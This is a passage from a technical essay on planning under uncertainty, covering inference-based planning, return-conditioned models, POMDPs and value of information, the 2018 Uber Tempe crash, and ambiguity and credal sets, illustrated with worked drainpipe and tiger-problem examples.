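Planning as probabilistic inference also treats luck as something the planner can choose, even though it keeps the probabilities in the model. It assumes that the planner has already succeeded and infers which actions the planner probably took. This turns planning into a statistical problem, so researchers can apply many existing methods to it.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on the subject, attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable, O, which records whether the step was "optimal". Its probability depends on the reward:

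p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a))

A reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, a reward of −1 gives 0.37, and a reward of −10 gives 0.000045. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 1, but all the payoffs on the roof are zero or negative. The planner then assumes that O = 1 at every step and applies Bayes' rule. Under that assumption, the probability of a course of events is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward.

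Suppose that, before considering the rewards, the planner regards climbing and calling as equally likely:

| Course of events | Original probability | exp(payoff) | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, arrive safely | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 62% |
| Climb, fall | 0.20 | 0.000045 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| Call for help | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 38% |

So the planner climbs with a probability of 62%. This is correct as an inference, because if we were told only that things had gone well on the roof, climbing would be the better guess about what had happened. But a report of success is evidence about luck as well as actions. Among the climbs in the table, the risk of a fall has dropped from 40% to about 1 in 33,000. The planner has in effect chosen its action for a nearly safe drainpipe instead of the real one.

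The same thing happens inside the Bellman equation. The standard version adds the expected value of the next state to the immediate reward. Levine shows that inference produces a different sum when the world is random:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Since the exponential is very large for good outcomes and close to zero for bad ones, the best outcome dominates the average. Climbing scores log(0.6 × e⁰ + 0.4 × e⁻¹⁰) = −0.51, which beats the −1 for calling, although its expected value is −4. Levine calls the result optimistic and says that it leads to risk-seeking behavior. (With the sign reversed, the same formula gives a cautious planner.)

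The score also barely depends on how bad the fall is. If a fall counts as −1,000 instead of −10, the expected value of climbing drops to −400, but the score stays at −0.51 because the term for the fall was already close to zero. Climbing beats calling whenever its chance of success is above e⁻¹, or 37%, so this planner would accept a risk of death of up to about 63% to avoid calling. The −ln p conversion also gave 0.51, since both methods penalize only the unlikelihood of the good outcome. Little and Thiébaux's conversion chose correctly only because their problem assigned no penalty to calling.

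Changing the units of the payoffs doesn't solve the problem. If the designer divides them all by 100, climbing scores −0.039 and calling scores −0.01, so the order is now right. But this makes the planner less optimistic only by making it almost indifferent between the two actions. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so with scores this close it climbs 49% of the time.

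### Holding the odds fixed

Levine's correction uses variational inference, which looks for the best approximation to a distribution among candidates of a restricted form. The planner may choose the probabilities of its own actions freely, but it must take the probabilities of the next state from the model. Every candidate q then has the form:

q(course of events) = p(s₁) × product over steps of [ q(a|s) × p(s′|s,a) ]

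Here p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state and q(a|s) is the policy. The planner compares each candidate with the distribution that it got by assuming success, and minimizes a standard measure of the difference between them, the average log ratio of their probabilities. The terms p(s′|s,a) appear in both distributions and cancel. What remains to maximize is:

E_q[ sum over steps of r(s,a) − log q(a|s) ]

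This is the expected total reward plus the entropy of the policy, so the planner gets a small bonus for varying its actions. The formula for Q becomes r(s,a) + E[V(s′)], where E is an ordinary average over outcomes.

In the roof example, climbing now scores −4 and calling −1, so the probability of climbing falls from 62% to e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹), or about 5%. The remaining 5% is due to the entropy bonus and shrinks as the payoffs grow. If the designer multiplies all the payoffs by 10, the corrected planner almost never climbs. The uncorrected one climbs more than 99.9% of the time, because its score for calling falls to −10 while its score for climbing stays at −0.51.

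The correction assumes that the transition probabilities are known, so it is not enough for an agent that has to learn how its world works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies a shortcoming in the framing Levine presents and recommends a modification called K-learning.

### Asking a model for a good result

Return-conditioned models, such as the well-known Decision Transformer, don't use an explicit model of the world. The designer collects recordings of earlier behavior and labels each with its return, or total reward. A sequence model, a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence, then learns to predict each action from the current state and the return that followed. To use it, the operator enters a high return, and the system performs the action the model predicts.

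Suppose the recordings come from 1,000 people stranded on the roof with the slippery pipe. Of the 500 who climbed, 300 arrived safely and 200 fell. The other 500 called for help.

| Return requested | People with that return | What they did | Average payoff from copying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Climbed | −4 |
| −1 | 500 | Called | −1 |
| −10 | 200 | Climbed | −4 |

An operator who asks for the best return, 0, gets a model that always climbs, because everyone who got that return had climbed and been lucky. The operator would do better by asking for a lower return, though asking for the worst one also produces a model that always climbs.

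Recording a million people instead of a thousand would change nothing, since the proportions would be the same. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling problem that has three actions. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, but one of them pays 1 half the time. If the recordings contain all three actions equally often, a third of the recordings with a return of 1 come from that gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it is trained on.

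They also prove that, with unlimited data, a return-conditioned model reliably delivers the requested result if and only if knowing the result would not change the probabilities of the next state, given what has happened so far. On the roof, the probability of a safe arrival is 0.6 after a climb, but 1 after a climb with return 0. Levine's correction prevents the same change in believed odds, though here the change comes from selecting recordings rather than from applying Bayes' rule to a model.

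Their remedy, ESPER, changes the return that the operator asks for. One network sorts the recordings into groups, and another predicts the next state from the history and the group label. Training penalizes the first network if the label improves that prediction. A label meaning "lucky climber" would be penalized because it reveals the safe arrival, but one meaning "climber" would not, because the recorded action already contains that information. Putting all the recordings into a single group would also avoid the penalty, so the labels must also help to predict the actions. ESPER then replaces each recording's return with the average for its group. In the roof example, every climber gets −4 and every caller gets −1. The highest return an operator can now ask for is −1, and the model responds to that request by calling for help.

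Paster and colleagues compared three methods on the gambling problem, Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. CQL, the method in the middle column, estimates the values of actions instead of conditioning on returns. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Return-conditioned model | CQL | ESPER |
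|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The return-conditioned model was far behind on the gambling problem but beat CQL at Connect Four. So chance is not the only thing that makes these tasks hard, and estimating values, as CQL does, does not guarantee a better result. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out the effect of luck and trained each method only three times, so the figures are better evidence that the fault exists than of how often it matters elsewhere.

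Asking for even higher returns causes a separate problem. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance rises with the requested return up to about the highest return in the recordings, then drops sharply. The paper mentions that a designer could discard the recordings with low returns before training. In a random world, this would again select for luck. If the designer keeps the best 30% of the roof recordings, all 300 are of people who climbed and were lucky.

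### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A sequence model can also draw false conclusions about facts from its own actions. Suppose the other drainpipe is equally likely to be sound or loose, and the recordings now come from caretakers who know which it is. They climb down when it is sound and call for help when it is loose. The recordings include their actions but not what they know about the pipe.

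In the recordings, half of the caretakers climb, and every climb ends safely. A model that imitates them will climb half of the time. Once it starts climbing, it predicts a safe arrival with certainty, because caretakers climb only when they know that the pipe is sound. But the model copies the climb without that knowledge, so the pipe is as likely to be loose as before, and the real risk is 40%.

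When a caretaker climbs the pipe, it is always sound, so p(sound | climb) = 1. When the model decides to climb, the probability that the pipe is sound is still 0.5. Treating that decision as evidence that the pipe is sound is an error that Ortega and colleagues described in 2021 and called auto-suggestive delusion. Their remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about hidden facts, and to let the agent learn only from what it observes afterwards, such as a creaking bracket.

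The mistake matters most when the agent could still change course. Suppose the person could call for help from a window halfway down. A planner that still accounted for its ignorance might stop there and call. The model continues because it predicts, from the recordings, that anyone already climbing will be safe. More recordings of caretakers won't correct this, but recordings of the model's own climbs would, since 40% of those climbs end in a fall.

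### When the mistake costs little

In defense of all three methods, the harm done by misplaced optimism depends on what happens after bad luck. Suppose the roof is low, and a slip loses 2 points and puts the person back where they started. With a 40% chance of slipping on each attempt, the person slips 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, times on average before getting down safely, so climbing is worth −1.33. An optimistic planner that climbs therefore does a third of a point worse than calling, compared with 3 points worse on the high roof. If a slip loses only 0.5 points, climbing is worth −0.33, and the optimistic planner is right to climb.

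The other argument for these planners is their speed, since a rough plan that is ready in time can be better than a perfect plan that comes too late. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues report that many of the planners in the 2008 competition, including the winner, used a classical planner in some way.

The mistake disappears when the world involves almost no chance. Levine's uncorrected inference is exact if the results of actions are certain, and a return-conditioned model can succeed by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. Paster and colleagues point out that most of the standard tests for such models, including simulated walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence about driving or holding a conversation, which are among their examples of tasks with real uncertainty.

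A designer who wants to save computation by replanning therefore needs to know whether the problem contains dead ends, and a determinized model may not reveal them all. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) explains that a state is a dead end if the all-outcomes version has no plan from it, but that a state can also be a dead end when that version does have a plan. If nobody were close enough to hear a call from the high roof, no policy could guarantee a safe descent, but the all-outcomes version would still have a one-step plan of climbing down and arriving safely.

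## Acting on beliefs when the state or the rules are unknown

In an MDP, the planner sees the current state before every choice. The person on the roof can't see the whole state, because nobody can tell from above whether the drainpipe is sound or loose. A planner in this position can track how likely each state is and choose its actions based on those probabilities. It can also work out how valuable it would be to find something out.

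### Partially observable MDPs

The standard model for hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains this model, which comes from operations research, to AI researchers. A POMDP has the states, actions, probabilities and rewards of an MDP, plus a set of possible observations and a table of their probabilities. The entry O(s′,a,o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′.

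One example is a robot that has a map of a large office building but makes mistakes about what it sees. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. If the robot chose each action from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and it could easily get stuck in a loop. Choosing somewhat randomly helps a little, but the robot needs a memory to do well.

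The robot can replace its whole history with a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, given all observations so far. For example, the robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of the fourth or seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that, if the robot has calculated its belief state correctly, no further detail about the past would improve its predictions. The belief state therefore satisfies the Markov assumption, so a planner can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

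### Updating a belief

After taking action a and observing o, the planner calculates its new belief b′ from its old belief b:

b′(s′) = O(s′,a,o) × Σ p(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|a,b)

The sum over all old states s gives the predicted probability that the action led to s′. The planner multiplies this by O(s′,a,o), which is high if the observation is likely in s′. Dividing by P(o|a,b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step for the effects of the action.

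Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal at square 3. The robot can recognize the goal, but the other squares look alike. Each move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way 10% of the time, and if the robot runs into an end wall, it stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal squares, and it moves east twice without seeing the goal.

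| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| After one move east | 10% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| After two moves east | 10% | 16% | 0% | 74% |

The robot has seen only ordinary squares. If it had started west of the goal, it would probably have reached the goal by now, so it is probably against the east wall and has good reason to turn around.

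### The tiger problem

In the best-known POMDP, an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure is behind the other, with even odds. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which gives a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

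An agent that opens a door at once can expect (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If it listens first, it should open the door where it did not hear the tiger:

| Reports so far | Probability that this door is safe | Expected payoff of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| One | 85% | −6.5 |
| Two that disagree | 50% | −45 |
| Two that agree | 97% | +6.7 |

The 97% comes from Bayes' rule. Two reports for the same side are both right with probability 0.85², or 0.7225, and both wrong with probability 0.15², or 0.0225. The probability that they are right is therefore 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97.

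After one report, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but opening a door still loses points on average because the penalty for the tiger is ten times the reward for the treasure. If the agent has only one action left, opening a door is better than listening when the probability that the door is safe is above 90%. When the puzzle repeats indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. Opening the door then earns 6.7 points on average. Reaching that point takes an average of 2.7 listens, which lose one point each, so each round earns about 4 points.

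The agent can follow this policy without an explicit belief state by keeping a count of left reports minus right reports. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening to 65%, the agent needed a lead of five reports, which takes about 15 listens on average. With less accurate listening, the agent must therefore track a larger count and listen more times.

A POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. All actions have payoffs and lead to observations, and most real actions both gather information and change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot that stops to ask a question arrives later, and one that keeps driving may learn it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

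### The value of information

The value of information is the amount by which an observation is expected to improve the planner's decision. For a single decision, it is:

Value of information = Σ P(o) × max over a of E[payoff | a, o] − max over a of E[payoff | a]

The first term is the average payoff if the planner sees the observation o and then picks the best action for it. The second is the payoff of the best action without the observation. The difference can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore what it sees, but any payoff lost in making the observation must still be subtracted.

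On the roof, the best action without a test is to call for help, which has a payoff of −1. Suppose the person can pull on the pipe to test whether it is sound or loose. The test is always right, but the effort reduces the payoff by 0.2. Half the time the pipe is sound and the person climbs down safely, for a payoff of 0. The other half of the time it is loose and the person calls for help, for −1. Before subtracting the effort, the average payoff is −0.5, so the test is worth 0.5 more than calling without testing. With the effort included, the expected payoff is −0.7, which is still better than calling at once.

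A less accurate test is worth much less:

| How often the test is right | Best payoff if it reports "sound" | Best payoff if it reports "loose" | Average | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 (climb) | −1 (call) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | −0.4 (climb) | −1 (call) | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 90% | −0.8 (climb) | −1 (call) | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 85% | −1 (call) | −1 (call) | −1 | 0 |

At a price of 0.2, the 90% test isn't worth buying, because the person would end up with −1.1. Information is valuable to a planner only if some possible result would change what it does. The 85% test provides about 0.39 bits of information, but it isn't worth having even for free, because a pipe that passes would still have a 12% risk of a fall, and the person would call regardless of the result.

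Two 85% tests can be worth having even when one alone is not. If their errors are independent and both report "sound", the probability that the pipe is loose drops to 3%, and climbing is then worth −0.24. Both tests report "sound" 37% of the time, so the pair is worth about 0.28. A planner that considers one test at a time would find the first worthless and never consider the second. A POMDP planner looks several steps ahead, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues describe its reasoning as similar to a value-of-information calculation but more complex.

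On the slippery pipe, a test is useless because the risk of a fall is 40% whatever the result. A test can be worth its drawbacks only when the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the example of medical tests, which sometimes hurt patients but are useful because of the later actions they make possible.

### When the rules are unknown

The method used so far for an unknown state also works when the planner doesn't know the rules that determine what its actions do. Badings and colleagues describe models that consist of several MDPs with the same states and actions but different probabilities, where the planner doesn't know which MDP it is in. A designer can turn such a model into a POMDP by adding a hidden variable to the state that identifies the real MDP. The condition of the drainpipe is such a variable. The calculation is the same whether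 we treat "loose" as a fact about the pipe or as a rule about what happens to people who climb it.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP applies this idea to any uncertainty about the rules that the planner can express as probabilities. Its state is a pair (s, b), where s is the visible state of the world and b is the planner's current belief about the rules. The Bellman equation becomes:

V(s,b) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a,b) V(s′,b′) ]

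Here p(s′|s,a,b) is the probability of the next state, averaged over the rules the planner considers possible, and b′ is the planner's belief after seeing s′. Because the value of the next step depends on b′, an action's value includes the benefit of what the planner would learn from it.

Suppose the roof is lower, so that a fall loses 10 points but does no lasting harm. The person has to come down once a day for n days and can't test the pipe, whose condition never changes. A planner that updates its beliefs but doesn't plan for learning compares −4 for climbing with −1 for calling, and calls. Since calling reveals nothing about the pipe, the planner makes the same comparison every day and always calls, for a total of −n.

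The alternative is to climb until the first fall and call from then on. If the pipe is sound, the person loses no points. If it is loose, the first fall comes after 1.25 descents on average, so the person loses 10 points for the fall and about n − 1.25 for calls on the remaining days. With even odds, the expected loss is (n + 8.75)/2, which is less than n if there are at least nine days. A Bayes-adaptive planner would therefore climb on the first day if there are nine days, but call every day if there are only eight. The first climb has an expected value of −4 points in either case, but over nine days the chance of discovering that the pipe is sound makes up for it.

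This kind of experiment makes sense only if the planner can survive it. On the original roof, the first fall is fatal, so the planner could never use what it learned.

People face the same trade-off when they learn to move. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026), a review that connects neuroscience with self-driving cars, describes it as a choice between learning a model and performing the task. People plan their eye movements to gather as much information as they can, which favors learning. They may also stiffen their limbs when they are unsure what forces to expect, which takes more effort but works reasonably well even if they learn nothing. Cooke and colleagues know of no framework that combines all these considerations in a single computation.

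A Bayes-adaptive planner has far more states to consider than an ordinary one. If the risk of a fall could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely at first, the planner has to count both safe descents and falls. After x safe descents and y falls, it estimates the risk on the next descent as (y + 1)/(x + y + 2). It needs separate counts for each pair of state and action whose results it is unsure about, and the number of possible combinations of counts grows with every step.

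### Why exact solutions are out of reach

A plan for a POMDP has to specify what to do after every series of observations. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two possible reports, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Good algorithms discard most of these without examining them, and Kaelbling and colleagues needed only five of the 27 two-step plans to cover every belief. Their best algorithm became impractical with more than about 15 states and 15 observations, while the coffee-fetching office robot problem has 400 states.

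Theory suggests that no clever algorithm will remove the difficulty. As Badings and colleagues report, a computer can find the best policy for an MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For POMDPs with no time limit, finding the best policy is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. If the designer limits the planner to a fixed amount of memory, the problem becomes decidable, but the best policy within that limit may be worse than the true optimum. Even finding the best policy with no memory at all is NP-hard when the planner may randomize its actions. (For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow.)

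These results are about the worst case, and many useful problems are easier. But designers who plan with hidden states in realistic settings nearly always have to approximate.

### Acting on the best guess

The simplest approximation is to pick the most likely state and act as if it were certain, which engineers call certainty equivalence. This works well when mistakes do little harm or when the planner is nearly always right about the state. In some control problems with linear dynamics, random noise and penalties that grow with the square of the error, a controller can treat its average estimate of the state as the truth without performing any worse.

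In the tiger problem, an agent that treats the most likely state as certain opens a door after the first report, for an expected payoff of −6.5. On the roof, if the pipe were 60% likely to be sound, the planner would assume it was and climb, for an expected payoff of −3.2. The most-likely version of FF-Replan makes the same mistake with actions by assuming that each will have its most likely outcome. Using the average state can be even worse, since a robot that is on either the fourth or the seventh floor is certainly not halfway between them.

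A planner that acts on its best guess about the state has no reason to gather information, because it treats that guess as certain. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore reject the most probable state as a general basis for action. A lost agent might need to ask for directions or read a map, and it can recognize that need only if its beliefs include how uncertain it is.

### QMDP, which expects to know everything in a moment

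Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling described a better shortcut, QMDP, in 1995. It first solves the problem as an ordinary MDP, as if the state were visible, which gives a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state. It then averages each action's values, weighting each state by its probability b(s), and chooses the action with the highest average, Σ b(s) Q(s,a).

Unlike a planner that acts on its best guess, QMDP accounts for the chance that the pipe is loose, so it correctly values climbing at −4. It also takes only about as long as solving the MDP. Its flaw is that Q(s,a) is calculated as if the planner will see the state from the next step on, so QMDP acts as if all its uncertainty will disappear after one action, whichever action it takes.

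Consider the person on the roof again, with even odds on the pipe and the choice of a perfect test for 0.2 or simply waiting a moment for 0.1:

| Action | Value according to QMDP | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | −4 | −4 |
| Call for help | −1 | −1 |
| Test the pipe | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Wait | −0.6 | −0.8 |

QMDP chooses to wait because it assumes the pipe's condition will be known afterwards, and waiting costs less than testing. The true value of waiting is −0.8, because the person would still have to pay for the test. Waiting gives no information about the pipe, so the planner repeats the same calculation and waits again, indefinitely.

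QMDP sometimes takes an action that provides information, but it never accepts a larger penalty in order to learn something. In the tiger problem, it listens only because listening has the smallest penalty of any action that delays the choice. If the agent could also wait in silence for a penalty of 0.5, QMDP would do that instead. The hindsight planner that stepped onto the ledge made a similar error, since it evaluated the step as if its later actions could use information it would not have.

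### Planning for the beliefs that matter

Better approximations keep the belief state but plan for fewer beliefs. Point-based planners, such as those in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, calculate values only for a sample of beliefs that the planner might reach, and use these values for similar beliefs. Other planners search forward from only their current belief each time they need to act. They sample possible states according to their probability, simulate what would happen from each, and plan again after the next observation.

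These methods can still identify when an observation is worth the effort, if they plan far enough ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues reported a very good approximate solution for a robot in a hallway with 89 states and 16 observations, a problem well beyond their exact algorithm. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a textbook chapter, lists applications including grasping objects, planning medical treatment, spoken dialogue systems and managing invasive species.

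### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
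|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
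| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new. As a result, it never combined the positions that showed the woman walking steadily toward the car's lane.

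The software also had no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It could use such a person's speed to assign them a crossing path, but only after classifying them as a pedestrian continuously for some time. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, while it checked that the danger was real or the human operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the operator at the start of this second. When the second ended, the rules allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. The software began to plan a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

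### What a belief state would have changed

In a POMDP, the woman's class would have been a hidden part of the state, and the software would have treated each classification as a noisy observation of it. The switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" would have spread its belief over several classes. The software would still have kept her earlier positions, because they are evidence about her movement whatever her class. An object that has moved sideways across a road for three seconds will probably keep going, whether it is a bicycle or a person.

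The recorded speeds suggest that this would have come in time. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car traveling at 44 miles per hour needs about 41 meters to stop, and the car was that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking the woman for more than three seconds.

By the same rough calculation, removing only the one-second delay would have achieved much less. If the software had started to brake within its limits at 1.2 seconds, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. Braking at full force from that point, which the software's limits didn't allow, would probably have brought the speed down to 10 miles per hour or less.

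After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. But that version also recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the improvement came from keeping her earlier positions.

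### What it would not have changed

Cooke and colleagues divide acting on partial information into two stages. The agent first infers what is happening and what may happen next and then weighs the risks to choose an action. Ignoring the woman's earlier positions was a fault in the first stage. The rules about braking belonged to the second stage, so better beliefs would not have changed them.

The one-second delay in effect gathered information without accounting for the risk of waiting. Listening in the tiger problem carries the same penalty each time, but a second of checking in Tempe used up about 60 feet of the road that the car needed for braking. A planner that weighed the value of the check against this lost distance could have started to brake while it checked, since a false alarm would then have caused only some discomfort and perhaps a risk from the traffic behind. Uber later removed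 the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

The rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable was based on treating all collisions as equally bad, as a planner with only a goal would. A planner with payoffs can account for how bad each collision is. A collision at 20 miles per hour is much better than one at 39, so braking is worthwhile even when it is too late to stop.

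The designer's choice of possibilities also limits a belief update. If the planner gives a probability of zero to people crossing outside crosswalks, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero, because the rule multiplies the old probability by the strength of the evidence. Uber had plenty of reason to include this possibility, since its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

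The crash also had causes unrelated to planning under uncertainty. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the victim's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

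## Ignorance that a single probability cannot express

A planner that keeps a belief state needs a starting probability for every possibility. The person on the roof gave even odds to a sound pipe and a loose one, but had no evidence for that figure, and 70-30 would have been just as defensible. Bayesians answer that any agent that chooses consistently acts as if it had one probability for each event, even if it cannot name the number. Their critics hold that an agent can know too little to have a single probability and should then choose by a different rule.

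### The Bayesian case

For a single descent, a Bayesian on the roof considers only whether the average risk of a fall is below 10%, as with the two drainpipes. The argument for this has four steps:

- Complete preferences: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or regards them as equally good, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- The sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result whenever some event happens, that shared result should not affect the choice between them.
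- Savage's theorem: in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent that meets these conditions, and a few more technical ones, acts as if it had a single probability for each event and maximized expected value.
- Averaging: if the risk of a fall is an unknown number θ, climbing is worth E[−10θ], which equals −10 × E[θ]. Only the average of θ affects the result.

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein stress a practical advantage of Savage's theory. A Bayesian takes the same actions whether they work out a complete plan in advance or wait for each piece of news, update by Bayes' rule and then choose.

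Critics accept the averaging step for an agent that has probabilities over θ. They reject one of the first two premises.

### The Ellsberg urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty that nobody can measure as a probability. Later economists used "ambiguity" for cases where an agent cannot settle on one distribution. Bogdan (2026) notes in *Free Energy Heuristics* that Knight's own idea was stronger, because it was that no single precise distribution can be specified. Knightian uncertainty here means that the agent has no grounds to choose one probability distribution.

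Daniel Ellsberg turned the distinction into a test in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays a prize if it wins:

| Bet | Winning marbles | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

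Many people prefer "red" to "blue" and also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they take the bet with known odds. No probabilities r, b and y for the three colors fit both choices, because the first requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

The choices break the sure-thing principle. "Red" and "blue" both lose if the marble is yellow. Making both bets win on yellow turns them into "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". The change is the same for each, so it shouldn't reverse the preference, but for many people it does.

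The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than commonly believed. People who show it may also be making a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that, outside laboratories, whoever offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can influence the odds. Avoiding bets with unknown odds is a good habit in those situations, but people also apply it to an urn that nobody is manipulating.

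Tossing a coin also weakens the case for preferring "red". *Randomize at your own Risk* describes this argument for bets on opposite events. Someone who tosses a fair coin and bets on blue if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails wins with probability ½b + ½y. Since b + y is 2/3, this probability is exactly 1/3, the same as for red, whatever the mix of blue and yellow marbles. So as long as the marbles are fixed before the toss, there is no reason to pay extra for the bet on red.

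Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes a probability that is hard to measure from a state of belief that contains no single probability. Only the second can justify Ellsberg's choices, because a person with one probability for blue, even a hidden one, would still be inconsistent in making them.

### Credal sets

A credal set is the set of probability distributions that an agent regards as admissible. For the urn, the credal set contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and the other two colors share the remaining 2/3. When the agent learns something, it updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule.

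An action then has a range of expected values instead of one. With C for the credal set:

Lower expectation: min over p in C of E_p[payoff]

Upper expectation: max over p in C of E_p[payoff]

Peter Walley built a general theory of statistics on these quantities in 1991. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* interprets them as prices. The agent would buy a bet at any price up to its lower expectation and sell it at any price from its upper expectation upward, whereas a Bayesian has one price for both. For a bet that pays 1 on blue, the agent's highest buying price is 0 and its lowest selling price is 2/3.

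Suppose the person on the roof knows only that drainpipes on houses of this age have fall risks between 2% and 40%. Climbing has an expected value of −10 times the risk, so it is worth between −4 and −0.2. Calling for help is worth −1 whatever the risk.

An interval for each event does not fully describe a credal set. In the urn, blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, and the two probabilities always add up to 2/3. An agent that stored only the two intervals would lose the information about the sum, so it could not tell that a bet on "blue or yellow" has a known chance of winning.

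### Four rules for choosing

Maximin expected value means choosing the action with the highest lower expectation. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from a set of axioms in 1989. The lower expectation is −4 for climbing and −1 for calling, so the person calls. In the urn, the lower expectation is 1/3 for "red" and 0 for "blue". It is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the rule produces both of Ellsberg's choices.

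The Hurwicz rule mixes the two ends:

Value = (1 − α) × lower expectation + α × upper expectation

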